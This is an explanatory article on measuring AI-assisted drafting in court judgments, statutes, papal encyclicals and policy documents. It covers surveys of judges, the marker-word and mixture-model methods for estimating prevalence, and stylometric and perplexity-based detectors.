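# Tracing the influence of AI assistants on laws, judgments, religious teaching and policy documents

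## How official texts are drafted and where an AI assistant enters

Courts, parliaments, ministries and churches publish normative documents, which are texts that bind or guide people who took no part in writing them. Examples include statutes, judgments, regulations, official policies and papal encyclicals (formal teaching letters from the pope). Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, some drafters have used AI assistants for part of the work, usually without disclosing it. Researchers tracing that influence have to work mostly from the published text. They ask how common the practice is, where it happens, and whether it changes anything beyond the style.

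An AI assistant runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. AI-assisted drafting means any use of an LLM that leaves words in the final text, including polishing a paragraph, translating one, or generating one from a single line of instruction. The category is broad because readers usually can't tell from the finished text alone which of these took place.

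### Why the wording lasts

Normative documents stay in use longer than most office prose because later officials cite them, lawyers argue over their phrases, and whoever drafts the next one copies the passages that worked. People still have to follow them after the judge has retired or the government has fallen.

Courts act through their published justifications more than other branches of government do, as the law professor Re points out in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* (2024). An appeals court often sends a case back for proceedings "consistent with this opinion", so the lower court must read the opinion to learn what it has been ordered to do. The rule that later courts follow as precedent also takes much of its content from the reasoning around it. Legislators mostly issue commands that are separate from the speeches made in support of them. Administrative agencies fall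 in between, because a regulation's validity may depend on the agency's explanation, but the two are still separate texts.

A careless sentence in a judgment can therefore affect later cases. When a lawyer misuses AI, the court can sanction the lawyer, and the damage usually ends with the case. The judge Schlegel writes in *Judges Using AI Wrongly Is Not Just a Problem* that a judge's own mistake, by contrast, becomes law and may affect cases that nobody has filed yet.

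### From research to signature

Official texts pass through many hands, and the order is much the same in most institutions. Take an opinion from a US federal court.

To prepare a judgment, the judge or a law clerk (a junior lawyer who works for the judge) first reads the filings and looks for precedents. An assistant can search case law, summarise a long record or list the arguments on each side. American judges say they use AI most at this stage. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a random sample of 502 of the country's 1,738 federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 replies. Of the judges who replied, 30.0% used AI for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents. For other people working in their chambers, the figures were 39.8% and 16.7%. Judges favoured tools built into legal databases such as Westlaw over general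 chatbots, and 38.4% had never used any of the AI tools listed in the survey at work. These figures are rough because fewer than a quarter of the sample replied, and judges uneasy about admitting AI use may have not replied or understated it.

Using an AI assistant for research leaves little trace in the final text. A clerk can read an AI summary and then write every word of the opinion unaided. The traces that do survive tend to be errors, such as invented cases, which people seldom produce themselves, though they do misquote real ones. Schlegel describes a federal judge who withdrew an opinion after a lawyer flagged quotations and authorities that turned out to be made up.

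An assistant can contribute the most words at the first draft. In 2023 the British appeal judge Colin Birss said he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and had put the resulting paragraph in his judgment. He said he already knew the answer and had been about to write much the same thing. Few American judges report doing this. According to the website Xira's account of the federal survey, 1.8% used AI to draft case documents such as orders and opinions, and 2.7% used it to edit them, which is about two and three judges respectively. The shares were higher for letters, emails and articles, at 7.3% for drafting and 4.5% for editing. These answers cover only the judges' own use, though, and someone else often writes the first draft.

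Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that federal judges are also trying AI for drafting jobs that most people don't picture as writing an opinion: jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings. A procedural history can go into the opinion almost unchanged, while a question asked at a hearing leaves no text there, even if the answer settles the case.

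The judge then revises the draft, and may ask an assistant to tighten it, soften its tone or look for holes in the argument. After revision, the amount of LLM wording in the text is a poor guide to how much the LLM contributed, because polishing with an assistant adds LLM phrasing to a person's reasoning, while heavy editing by hand can remove it from a draft that an LLM wrote.

Most American opinions are not translated, but other institutions depend on translation. Canada's federal courts sometimes publish in both English and French, and the Vatican publishes in many languages. When Pope Leo XIV issued *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI, in May 2026, reporters asked whether it had been written in English. The National Catholic Register's *Inside the Launch of ‘Magnifica Humanitas’* (2026) reports that a Vatican official replied that there was "no original" version, which would make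 sense if contributors of several nationalities each supplied parts. The Latin text traditionally settles disputes over meaning, but the Vatican had not yet released one.

An AI assistant that translates a text chooses nearly every word of the translation, even if it adds no ideas. Testing only the English translation may therefore detect the translator's use of AI when the author used none. Conversely, a human translator working from an AI-written Italian draft may remove the phrasing that would identify it as AI-written. A finding about one language version doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

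Next, other people approve the text, such as fellow judges on a panel, a ministry's lawyers or a committee of bishops. An assistant can summarise the draft for a reviewer or check it for contradictions, but this will rarely add any of the assistant's words to the text. Approval is also the last chance to catch earlier mistakes, and it can fail. Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the federal judge Julien Neals blamed an intern's use of generative AI for mistakes in a June opinion that had already reached the court's docket. He was answering a letter from Senator Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee.

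Signing is the last step. It adds only a name to the text, but it makes the draft an act of the institution, and from then on the public sees one author.

### Hidden authors before AI

Official texts often had more than one author long before chatbots. Re writes that clerks "ghostwrite" the vast majority of American judicial opinions, and that judges borrow from one another, from the parties' filings and from scholarly articles, not always with full credit. Re compares a judge's chambers to an art studio, where a master supervises the apprentices and then signs the canvas. Much of what judges publish is "ratified rationalizations", justifications that someone else wrote and the judge later endorsed. The Vatican works similarly. The Substack writer pflawler says in *Infighting in the Roman Curia?* that it is no secret that experts regularly draft papal documents, and that they don't draft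 them in Latin.

So "who wrote it?" had no simple answer to begin with. Clerks even leave a statistical mark on their judges' prose.

Re argues that AI assistants could threaten judicial authority in a way that clerks do not. On Re's account, people tend to grant an opinion its full authority only if the deciding court has itself offered an adequate justification. It isn't enough that an outside commentator could have supplied one. Drafting by clerks is in tension with this idea but still compatible with it, because the public regards court staff as expert and special, whereas anyone can use an AI assistant. Once readers know that a judge could get a persuasive argument for almost any conclusion in a contested case, they learn little from finding one in an opinion. They may then judge rulings by who voted for them and which groups applaud. Re concludes that judicial authority "may depend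 on human authorship", and suggests that some courts could renounce the tools and keep their prestige, much as chess grandmasters have kept theirs.

A judge can adopt a clerk's draft by reading it and agreeing with it, and the same should work for an LLM's draft, provided the judge reads it carefully before signing. The Neals episode shows that such reading can't be taken for granted. Re also allows that assistants could improve matters, for instance by supplying reasons where litigants now get a one-line denial, or by giving the best opposing arguments to a judge who hasn't yet decided. The essay is openly speculative, proposing a mechanism without measuring public trust.

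### Wording, selection and position

Some judges already try to control where AI enters the drafting process. In LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026), one judge who permits AI in chambers has a "firm policy" against using it to generate the content of orders or opinions. Another lets clerks use it only for legal research on Westlaw. If clerks obey, rules like these keep LLM phrasing out of the opinion, but the LLM can still influence it in three ways.

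An assistant's phrases can end up in the text. The assistant can also influence which facts, precedents and arguments reach the drafter and stay in the document, and what the document decides or commands.

Detectors directly measure only wording. A clerk might ask an assistant for the leading cases, read the five it returns and write every sentence alone. Even a perfect detector would find nothing, though a sixth case might have changed the outcome. Another clerk might spend a month in the library, reach a conclusion and then have a chatbot polish the prose. The detector may flag every paragraph, although the chatbot may have contributed nothing to the substance. To learn whether an assistant influenced the selection of material or the position taken, researchers need evidence besides the finished text, such as earlier drafts or experiments in which people write with and without an assistant.

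In practice, the forms of influence overlap. Re divides an appellate decision into the rule, the result and the opinion, and asks whether the judge reaches each one independently of AI, with its guidance or by delegating the choice to it. Guidance on the opinion seems the most imminent. But a judge who has settled the rule and the result alone may reconsider them while drafting, because the planned opinion "wouldn't AI-write". Judges have long described similar difficulty in writing some opinions themselves, and they treat it as a warning that the position may be weak. Re expects this warning to become less frequent on balance, because an assistant can produce a plausible opinion for a weak view. Even help with wording alone could therefore leave a bad position uncorrected.

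### The terms of measurement

Researchers who trace AI influence on official texts start with a corpus, a collection of texts such as every judgment one court issued between 2015 and 2026. Their main tool is stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, which they use to infer who or what wrote a text. They also have to allow for register, the style customary in one kind of text. Judgments repeat set formulas that would look odd in an email, and researchers who ignore this can mistake a profession's conventions for signs of AI writing.

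A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags as AI-written. If it flags 2 of 200 judgments from 1995, when no judge had an LLM, its false positive rate on those judgments is 1%. Its sensitivity is the share of AI-assisted texts that it flags. If it flags 80 of 100 judgments that researchers know clerks drafted with an assistant, its sensitivity on those judgments is 80%. Both rates depend on the texts in the test, so a rate measured on student essays may not hold for statutes.

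Those errors matter less when estimating how much of a collection is AI-assisted than when judging a particular document. A researcher can estimate the total without identifying any single AI-assisted document, because errors of a known size can be subtracted. When judging one document, a false positive wrongly attributes AI use to a named person. Koebler (2026), in *The Department of Justice Is Using AI Detector Pangram Against Defense Attorneys*, reports that US prosecutors have already used a commercial detector against defense attorneys.

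## Measuring AI use across a large collection of texts

The prevalence of AI assistance is the share of documents in a collection drafted with an LLM's help. Most attempts to measure it concern scientific papers, because there are millions of them, they resemble one another, and anyone can download them. Researchers can apply the same methods to judgments or ministry circulars only if the collection shares certain properties with scientific papers.

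### Marker words

A marker word is one that LLMs use more than people do and whose frequency rose sharply after chatbots spread. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) looked for such words in 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. They adapted the method used to measure excess mortality, which compares deaths in a pandemic year with the number predicted from earlier years. For each word, they extended a straight line through its 2021 and 2022 frequencies to 2024 and compared the prediction with the actual frequency. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as predicted.

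They then sorted the excess words by hand into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "intricate", which authors can use on any topic. Nearly all the excess words during the COVID pandemic were content words, but in 2024 nearly all were style words. There were 379 of these style words, and two thirds were verbs. A new research topic wouldn't lead authors in every field to write "showcasing", so LLMs are by far the most likely cause.

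A little algebra turns a word count into a prevalence. Let $q$ be the share of documents that contain a given marker, and $p_{\text{human}}$ the share that would contain it if nobody used an LLM. Let $p_{\text{LLM}}$ be the share of AI-assisted documents that contain it, and $\beta$ the prevalence. Then

$$q = (1-\beta)\,p_{\text{human}} + \beta\,p_{\text{LLM}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta = \frac{q - p_{\text{human}}}{p_{\text{LLM}} - p_{\text{human}}}.$$

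Researchers can count $q$, and they can estimate $p_{\text{human}}$ by extending the trend from before ChatGPT. They can't observe $p_{\text{LLM}}$, because nobody knows which documents are the AI-assisted ones. But $p_{\text{LLM}}$ is a share, so it can't exceed 1, and putting 1 in its place makes the fraction as small as it can be:

$$\beta \ge \frac{q - p_{\text{human}}}{1 - p_{\text{human}}}.$$

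In *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) do this calculation for the word "these". Half of biomedical abstracts contained it in December 2025, whereas the earlier trend predicted a third. That gives $(0.50 - 0.33)/(1 - 0.33) = 0.17/0.67$, or about 0.25, so authors used an LLM on at least 25% of the abstracts.

An example with 100 abstracts shows the reason for dividing by 0.67. About 33 of them would have contained "these" anyway, so using an LLM on those 33 did not raise the count. The 17 extra abstracts all come from the other 67, so at least a quarter of the 67 were processed with an LLM. Presumably a quarter of the 33 were too.

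The 25% figure rests on the assumption that people who use LLMs would otherwise have written "these" as often as everyone else, although Holzwarth and colleagues describe their approach as assumption-free. If LLM users would have written it less often, 25% may be too high, and the only safe minimum is the raw surplus of 17%.

### From one word to hundreds

A single word gives a weak bound because many AI-assisted abstracts don't contain it, so researchers count the documents that contain at least one word from a set. As the set grows, the probability $p_{\text{LLM}}$ that an AI-assisted text contains at least one of the words approaches 1, and the bound approaches the true prevalence.

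People also use these words, so if the set includes enough of them, nearly every human-written text will contain at least one. The formula then divides one tiny number by another, and a small error in the baseline can greatly change the result.

Holzwarth and colleagues look for a set between these extremes. They take the 379 markers from the earlier study and keep only those rarer than some threshold. A low threshold admits only unusual words such as "delves", while a higher one also admits more common words. They try 19 thresholds, discard any that gives a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) above 2.5 percentage points, and keep the highest remaining bound. For abstracts in December 2025, the chosen threshold gives a bound of 68%, while the 200 rarest markers together give only 11%. At the chosen threshold, almost every document contains a marker, so $p_{\text{LLM}}$ must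 be close to 1. They therefore treat the result as an estimate of the prevalence rather than a minimum.

Picking the highest of several noisy estimates tends to bias the result upward, and the cap on the standard error limits this bias but doesn't remove it. To check the procedure, Holzwarth and colleagues simulated 100,000 documents and 500 marker words, with each word between 1.5 and 6 times as common in LLM text as in human text. They set the true prevalence at values from 0 to 100% and recovered it to within 2 percentage points every time.

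The simulation confirms that the arithmetic works but not that the baseline is right, because the simulated human frequencies were known in advance rather than extrapolated. It also gave all the simulated writers the same habits.

Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, tested extrapolation more directly, on 398,296 abstracts. Lee measured the surplus in various years before ChatGPT, when it should have been zero. The largest surplus for a single word was between 0.1 and 2.2 percentage points, and the surplus for a set of words never exceeded 2.9 points. A straight line therefore forecast human vocabulary fairly well in those years. Nobody can run the same test on 2025 or 2026, because people may have picked up chatbot words themselves, raising the true baseline above the line.

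### Results for biomedical papers

Holzwarth and colleagues applied the method to 1,194,287 open-access English-language papers published from 2017 to 2025, with 2018 to 2022 as the baseline. They estimated that authors had used an LLM somewhere in 19% of full papers in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. The estimate for December 2025 alone was 89%, with a standard error of 3 points.

A long text offers more places to use an LLM and more chances for a marker to appear, so long and short sections can't be compared fairly. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore also took a random 255-word passage, about the length of an abstract, from each section. In December 2025 they estimated AI assistance in 68% of passages from Discussion sections, where authors interpret their findings, and 32% of passages from Methods sections, where they list what they did. The figure for whole Methods sections was 54%,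 so authors had often used an LLM on only part of the section.

A paper may count toward the 89% if AI reworked just one paragraph, and the median paper in the collection runs to about 5,000 words, so the figure doesn't mean that AI wrote nine papers in ten. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a survey of 5,229 researchers, published in 2025, in which 28% had used AI to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft. Both uses would raise the prevalence, and the marker method can't distinguish between them. Likewise, if AI assistance were found in 60% of a court's judgments, the judges could still have written every argument themselves.

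The estimates for papers published in 2025 varied widely by country, from 28% when the first author worked in the UK to 85% when the first author worked in South Korea. The estimate was 37% for the countries where most people speak English natively, taken together, and 72% for the rest of the world. Translation and language help probably explain much of the difference, but Kobak and colleagues note that native speakers may use LLMs about as often and be better at noticing and deleting the odd-sounding words.

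The British figure is also uncertain, with a standard error of 7 points. Before LLMs, 91% of British papers already contained at least one word from the set used for this comparison, compared with 72% of South Korean papers, so the British share had very little room to rise.

The same numbers are relevant to the assumption about who uses LLMs. Authors outside the English-speaking countries used the markers less before 2023 and appear to use LLMs more now, and the formula overestimates use in that situation. The word set used for the country comparison gives an estimate of 68% for the whole collection in 2025, while averaging the estimates for the two groups of countries, weighted by their number of papers, gives roughly 61%. The comparison is rough because the paper counts cover all nine years and some papers list no country, but an overestimate of several percentage points seems plausible,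 though it wouldn't change the overall picture. Holzwarth and colleagues also note that over 70% of respondents to a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley used LLMs for help with writing.

### Why the figures for 2024 were so low

Holzwarth and colleagues now estimate the share of AI-assisted texts at 31% for biomedical abstracts in 2024 and 52% for full papers. People still quote much smaller numbers. Kobak and colleagues put the share for biomedical abstracts in 2024 at at least 13.5%. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, searched the full text of papers in all fields and found more than 10% for the same year.

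The older studies relied on the frequency gap, $q - p_{\text{human}}$. Rearranging the first equation shows that the gap equals $\beta\,(p_{\text{LLM}} - p_{\text{human}})$, so it is smaller than $\beta$ unless every AI-assisted text contains a marker and no human text does. Suppose that half of a collection is AI-assisted, and that a set of markers appears in 60% of AI-assisted texts and 20% of the others. The gap is then 20 percentage points, while the true share is 50%. Kobak and colleagues said that their figure was a lower bound, but people repeated the figure more often than the caveat.

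Gray's study is still useful for its control group. Gray ran the same calculation on the words "red", "blue" and "yellow", which LLMs would not be expected to favour, and found a surplus of 0.6% of papers, compared with 12.2% for papers with at least two of eight strong markers. The rise was therefore real, even if more authors contributed to it than the gap suggests.

In Lee's Korean data, different statistics give very different results for the same texts. For abstracts published between January and August 2026, the best single word gives a minimum of 16.1% and a set of words gives a minimum of 33.0%, while the estimator from Holzwarth and colleagues gives a full estimate of 72.1%. These figures are consistent, but comparing a minimum for one country's courts with a full estimate for another's could easily lead someone to report a difference in AI use that doesn't exist.

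Marker lists also go out of date. Gray reports that authors began dropping several well-known markers in March and April 2024, just after researchers had publicised them, while less famous ones kept rising. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, also found that some markers declined between 2024 and 2025 while others continued to increase. New models also produce different markers. In Lee's data, the Korean verb for "contribute" fell from 11.9% of abstracts in 2025 to 7.8% in 2026, while the verb for "suggest" rose to 21.4%, four times its expected level. A study of 2026 judgments that relied on "delve" would miss most of the AI-assisted text.

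### Asking a model for the missing number

The alternative approach tries to measure $p_{\text{LLM}}$ directly, by having an LLM write the same kind of text and counting how often it uses each word. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* using peer reviews, which are experts' reports on papers submitted to a conference.

They began with reviews from before ChatGPT. Then they gave GPT-4 papers along with reviewing instructions and collected the reviews it produced. For every adjective, they counted the share of sentences that contained it in the human pile and in the GPT-4 pile. "Commendable", for instance, is much more common in the second. From these counts they could calculate, for any new sentence $x$, the probability $P(x)$ that a human reviewer would use that combination of adjectives and the probability $Q(x)$ that GPT-4 would. If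 a share $\beta$ of the sentences in a collection comes from the LLM, the log-likelihood of the whole collection is

$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\big((1-\beta)\,P(x_i) + \beta\,Q(x_i)\big).$$

The estimate is the value of $\beta$ that makes this largest. The method uses a mixture model, which treats the collection as a blend of two sources.

Liang and colleagues tested the model on mixes of human and AI text with a known AI share, from 0 to 25%, and the error stayed below 2.4 percentage points. They then estimated that LLMs had written or substantially modified 10.6% of the sentences in reviews for ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference, and 16.9% of those in reviews for EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing. They found no significant rise in LLM use in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals.

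"AI-assisted" has a narrower meaning here than in the marker studies. The estimate barely changed when Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct only the typos and grammar in old reviews, but the model did detect reviews that an LLM had expanded from a short outline. Because the estimate is a share of sentences, the 10.6% could come from a tenth of the reviewers or from a much larger number who each used an LLM for a few lines.

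The method's weak point is that researchers have to guess which model the writers used and what they asked it to do. When Liang and colleagues repeated the ICLR estimate using AI text from GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4, it rose from 10.6% to 16.3%. The share wrongly attributed to AI in the previous year's reviews, which reviewers finished before ChatGPT existed, also rose, from 1.6% to 3.6%, so part of the increase was error.

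Estimates for scientific abstracts disagreed even more. Geng and Trotta (2024), in *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*, asked GPT-3.5 to "revise the following sentences" in 10,000 abstracts from 2022 and used the resulting changes in word frequency as their reference. They estimated that about 35% of computer-science abstracts on the preprint server arXiv were in LLM style by January 2024. A separate study by Liang's group, which used different reference texts, estimated 18% for arXiv computer-science abstracts at almost the same time.

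For example, suppose that a marker used to appear in 10% of abstracts and now appears in 16%. If the reference LLM puts it in 27% of the texts it handles, the prevalence is $0.06/0.17$, or 35%. If the reference LLM puts it in 43% of them, the prevalence is $0.06/0.33$, or 18%. Light revision changes the vocabulary less than fresh drafting does, so a larger share of abstracts must have been revised to explain the same shift. Geng and Trotta were aware of this and preferred to call their result "LLM impact" rather than a proportion.

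Both figures are now out of date. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2025) extended the analysis to 1.12 million papers and reached 22.5% for computer-science abstracts by September 2024. However, the estimates still depend on the prompts used to generate the AI text for comparison. Lee generated 1,437 Korean abstracts with models from three companies and estimated how prevalent LLM use would have to be to explain the vocabulary of 2026. The estimate was 77 to 97% if authors had LLMs draft abstracts the way Lee's prompts did, but even 100% would not explain the vocabulary if they only had LLMs polish finished text.

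For official texts, the marker method seems the better first choice because people outside a ministry don't know what its drafters type into a chatbot. The mixture model is better when the records before 2023 cover too short a period to show a trend, since it requires only a reasonable amount of older text.

### Which institutional collections qualify

Both methods need many documents of the same kind. The error from counting a marker in $n$ independent documents is about $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$, and dividing by $1 - p_{\text{human}}$ gives the error in the prevalence. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many documents. With the figures for "these", 1,000 documents give a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, just inside the limit that Holzwarth and colleagues set. The standard error rises to about 7.5 points with a hundred documents and about 22 with a dozen.

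These are best cases, because extrapolating the baseline adds its own error. The biomedical study included 28,649 papers from Canada, yet its estimate for Canada still has a standard error of 14 points, again because most Canadian papers already contained a marker before LLMs existed. This method works worst on formal English by skilled native writers, and many judgments are written in that kind of English.

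A court system that publishes thousands of judgments a year, and did so from 2018 to 2022, could have enough texts to meet the requirement, but those texts may not be independent. Lee calculated uncertainty by resampling whole journals, since abstracts from the same journal resemble one another, and a study of courts would have to do the same with judges. Three thousand judgments from fifteen judges may provide little more information about habits of AI use than a sample of fifteen people.

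The baseline also must not shift for reasons unrelated to AI. When Lee first ran the analysis on a year before ChatGPT, the phrase "conclusion and suggestions" appeared 33 times as often as expected because some journals had started to require section headings in their abstracts. Lee removed the headings and kept only journals that published both before and after 2023. Courts change their templates too, and public databases add new courts over time, so a study of judgments would need both precautions.

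Quotation can distort these measurements, a problem that hardly arises with scientific abstracts. If lawyers draft their filings with an LLM and a judge quotes them at length, markers of LLM use will become more common in the judge's rulings even if the judge has never used one. Researchers would have to remove quoted passages first, and they would still miss unmarked borrowing.

The marker list would also need to come from legal prose, because a word that stands out in a biomedical abstract may be routine in a courtroom. Lee chose the markers using half of the journals and measured them in the other, which stops chance fluctuations from inflating the result. However, changes of subject can be mistaken for changes of style. When Lee kept only the words that three language models all classified as style, the minimum for 2026 fell from 33.0% to 14.7%. A wave of litigation on a new topic could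 similarly change a court's vocabulary.

Press releases and routine administrative decisions are probably the easiest official texts to study because they are numerous and fairly uniform. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society*, fitted the mixture model to 15,919 press releases from United Nations country teams, and its error on test blends stayed below 3.3 points. Statutes are harder to study because a parliament may pass only a few dozen a year, and an amending act can consist largely of wording that earlier legislators wrote.

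This method doesn't work for encyclicals. Pope Francis issued four in twelve years, only one of them between 2018 and 2022, so there is no trend to extend. Cutting an encyclical into a few hundred paragraphs doesn't help much, because the paragraphs all come from the same few drafters and deal with the same subject. At most, this would give an estimate for that one text, and judging a single text requires a different kind of tool.

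## How a detector judges a single document

A detector gives a text a number, and whoever runs it decides how high the number must be to count as a sign of AI. Depending on the detector, the number may be a distance from a known writer's habits, the predictability of the wording, a neural network's estimate, or a count of words that an AI provider secretly favoured. The same court judgment can score high on one detector and low on another, so a bare report that "a detector flagged it" is hard to interpret.

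### Function words and Burrows's Delta

Scholars used stylometry to settle disputes over authorship long before LLMs existed. They got much of their evidence from function words such as "the", "of" and "which", because writers need them whatever the subject. Mikros (2025) explains in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* that writers also choose these words mostly without thinking, so their habits are hard to disguise.

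John Burrows proposed the best-known measure, Burrows's Delta, in 2002. The researcher picks the $m$ most frequent words in a set of texts and finds the frequency $f_i$ of each word $i$ in every text. Raw frequencies would let "the" swamp everything else, so the researcher converts each one to a z-score, the number of standard deviations $\sigma_i$ by which it differs from the average $\mu_i$. Delta is the average gap between the z-scores of the disputed text $Q$ and those of a candidate author $A$:

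$$\Delta(Q,A)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|z_i(Q)-z_i(A)\big|,\qquad z_i=\frac{f_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Here is an invented example with three words, in uses per 1,000 words, with z-scores in brackets. Real studies use hundreds of words.

| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Disputed opinion | Judge | Clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 4 | 64 (+1.0) | 56 (−1.0) | 62 (+0.5) |
| of | 40 | 4 | 38 (−0.5) | 42 (+0.5) | 36 (−1.0) |
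| which | 6 | 2 | 8 (+1.0) | 7 (+0.5) | 9 (+1.5) |

The gaps between the opinion and the judge are 2, 1 and 0.5, so the judge's Delta is 3.5/3, or about 1.17. All three gaps for the clerk are 0.5, so the clerk's Delta is 0.5. The clerk is the more likely author because the clerk's Delta is lower.

The clerk is only the more likely of these two candidates, though. Some candidate always comes out nearest, even if the real author isn't on the list. Delta is also a distance, which *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) converts into a probability using a formula with a constant, set at 20 to spread the results out. With Deltas of 0.5 and 0.6, the formula gives the nearer candidate a probability of 88%, but a constant of 5 would give 62%. The same study found that passages shared among the Gospels clearly affected the scores, and judgments and statutes also share a lot of wording.

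### What law clerks reveal about a second hand

Law clerks gave researchers a chance to look for hidden authors in official prose before anyone had a chatbot. Rosenthal and Yoon (2011), in *Detecting Multiple Authorship of United States Supreme Court Legal Decisions*, counted 63 function words in 1,112 majority opinions by eight justices. They assumed that a justice who writes alone will sound much the same from case to case, while one who relies on clerks, who usually stay for a year, will sound more varied. Their main measure of variety was

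$$V=\frac{1}{63(K-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=0}^{63}\frac{(c_{ij}-e_{ij})^2}{e_{ij}},$$

where $K$ is the number of opinions, $c_{ij}$ is how often word $j$ appears in opinion $i$, and $e_{ij}$ is how often it would appear if the justice used it at the same rate everywhere. All the other words together count as $j=0$. Pure chance gives a $V$ of about 1.

Justice Kennedy, who was reputed to rely heavily on clerks, scored 4.12, and Justice Scalia, who was reputed to write his own opinions, scored 3.13. When Rosenthal and Yoon repeatedly drew 100 opinions from each, Kennedy's were more varied over 99.99% of the time. Both scored about 2.5 on their dissents, which justices are more likely to write alone.

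The difference is real, but it may not come from the clerks. When Rosenthal and Yoon pooled the opinions of Scalia, Rehnquist and Breyer, three justices they believed to be fairly consistent authors, the combined score was only 3.46, well below Kennedy's alone. Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, which has one author, scored 3.00, while Mill's *On Liberty* and *The Communist Manifesto* together scored 2.41. Variety is therefore a weak guide to the number of writers. Rosenthal and Yoon call it "only circumstantial evidence", since a low score could also mean that a justice edits closely or that the clerks are good mimics.

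They had more success telling two justices apart. Given other opinions by both, a simple classifier assigned a new one to the right justice nearly 90% of the time for many pairs, but only 60 to 66% for Rehnquist and Thomas. Finding one odd opinion in a single justice's work was much harder. They hid a Scalia opinion among Kennedy's and ranked them all by how badly each fitted the rest. The method scored 64, where guessing scores 50 and a perfect result is 100. Looking for one AI-assisted judgment in a judge's output is a similar task.

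Rosenthal and Yoon couldn't check who had written each opinion, but a 2012 paper by Bodwin, Rosenthal and Yoon, *A Statistical Approach to Judicial Authorship*, did so with help from the federal appeals judge Frank Easterbrook. He writes his own opinions but lets each clerk draft one, usually near the end of the clerk's year. The researchers ranked each year's opinions by how unlike Easterbrook's writing they seemed, using function words, rare words, punctuation and patterns in the 100 most common words. Easterbrook then told them which ones his clerks had drafted.

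As a check, the researchers planted one opinion by a colleague of Easterbrook's in each of 26 years. On average, these opinions came 26% of the way down the list, while guessing would have put them halfway, and in eight years the planted opinion came first. The clerks' drafts came 45% of the way down, barely better than guessing. When the researchers refitted the method to half of the known clerk drafts, the rest still came 40% of the way down, an improvement that chance could explain.

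Easterbrook's clerks had months to absorb his style, and he edited their drafts heavily, so this is close to the hardest case. A chatbot's draft should be easier to detect when a judge signs it unread. But a conscientious judge would rework the draft, roughly as Easterbrook did, and then function words alone probably won't reveal the chatbot's part in it.

Style also changes for reasons unrelated to who is writing. The strongest pattern Bodwin and colleagues found in the common words was a slow shift over the years that Easterbrook shared with his fellow judges. It accounted for 22% of the variation, while the pattern that set him apart accounted for 9%. Judgments from some courts have no personal style to compare with. Mascini and Holvast (2023), in *Does Delegation of Drafting Duties to Law Clerks Result in Judgments*, counted 322 judges and 519 clerks in the Dutch administrative judgments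 published in 2020. The judges and clerks work together in changing combinations, and the judges leave most of the drafting to the clerks.

### Treating the LLM as an author

Researchers can add LLM-written text to the comparison as if the LLM were another candidate author. Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya (2025) tried this with Russian diaries in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Trigram–Cosine Stylometric Delta*. Classic Delta detected imitations of the writer Mikhail Prishvin by chatbots that had two of his entries as samples. It failed to detect entries by a model that the researchers had trained further on his diaries, even though that model's entries were partly nonsense. Counting three-word sequences and using a different distance formula separated human from AI text much better. However, the researchers compared blocks of about 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is longer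 than many judgments.

A detector can also look for habits that LLMs share. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, measured 14 features in about 45,000 human-written and AI-generated texts. The AI texts had a more varied vocabulary and more even word use. When an LLM edited a human text, however, the vocabulary became only slightly more varied and word use became less even. Editing most clearly reduced the share of content words, a feature that had been of little use for recognising generated text. A detector built to find wholly generated documents may therefore miss the AI editing that judges and officials are more likely to use.

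### Predictability

An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a detector can run a finished text through an LLM and measure how predictable it was. The usual summary is perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big).$$

If the model gives each of the $n$ tokens a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. LLMs tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity suggests that AI wrote the text. The original version of GPTZero, a commercial detector, combined perplexity with "burstiness", which is how much perplexity varies across the text, according to *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024).

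DetectGPT, a method from 2023, compares a text with slightly altered copies of itself. A second model replaces some of the phrases to produce $k$ variants $\tilde{x}_1,\dots,\tilde{x}_k$, and the detector computes

$$D(x)=\log p(x)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p(\tilde{x}_j).$$

An LLM usually generates wording to which it assigns a high probability, so almost any change makes the text less probable and $D$ is large. People don't choose their words according to the model's probabilities, so a change to their text may raise its probability as easily as lower it.

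Binoculars, from 2024, tries to correct for unusual subjects, which make any text look surprising, whoever wrote it. It divides the text's perplexity under one model by a measure of how improbable a related model's predictions are under the first. A low ratio suggests that AI wrote the text.

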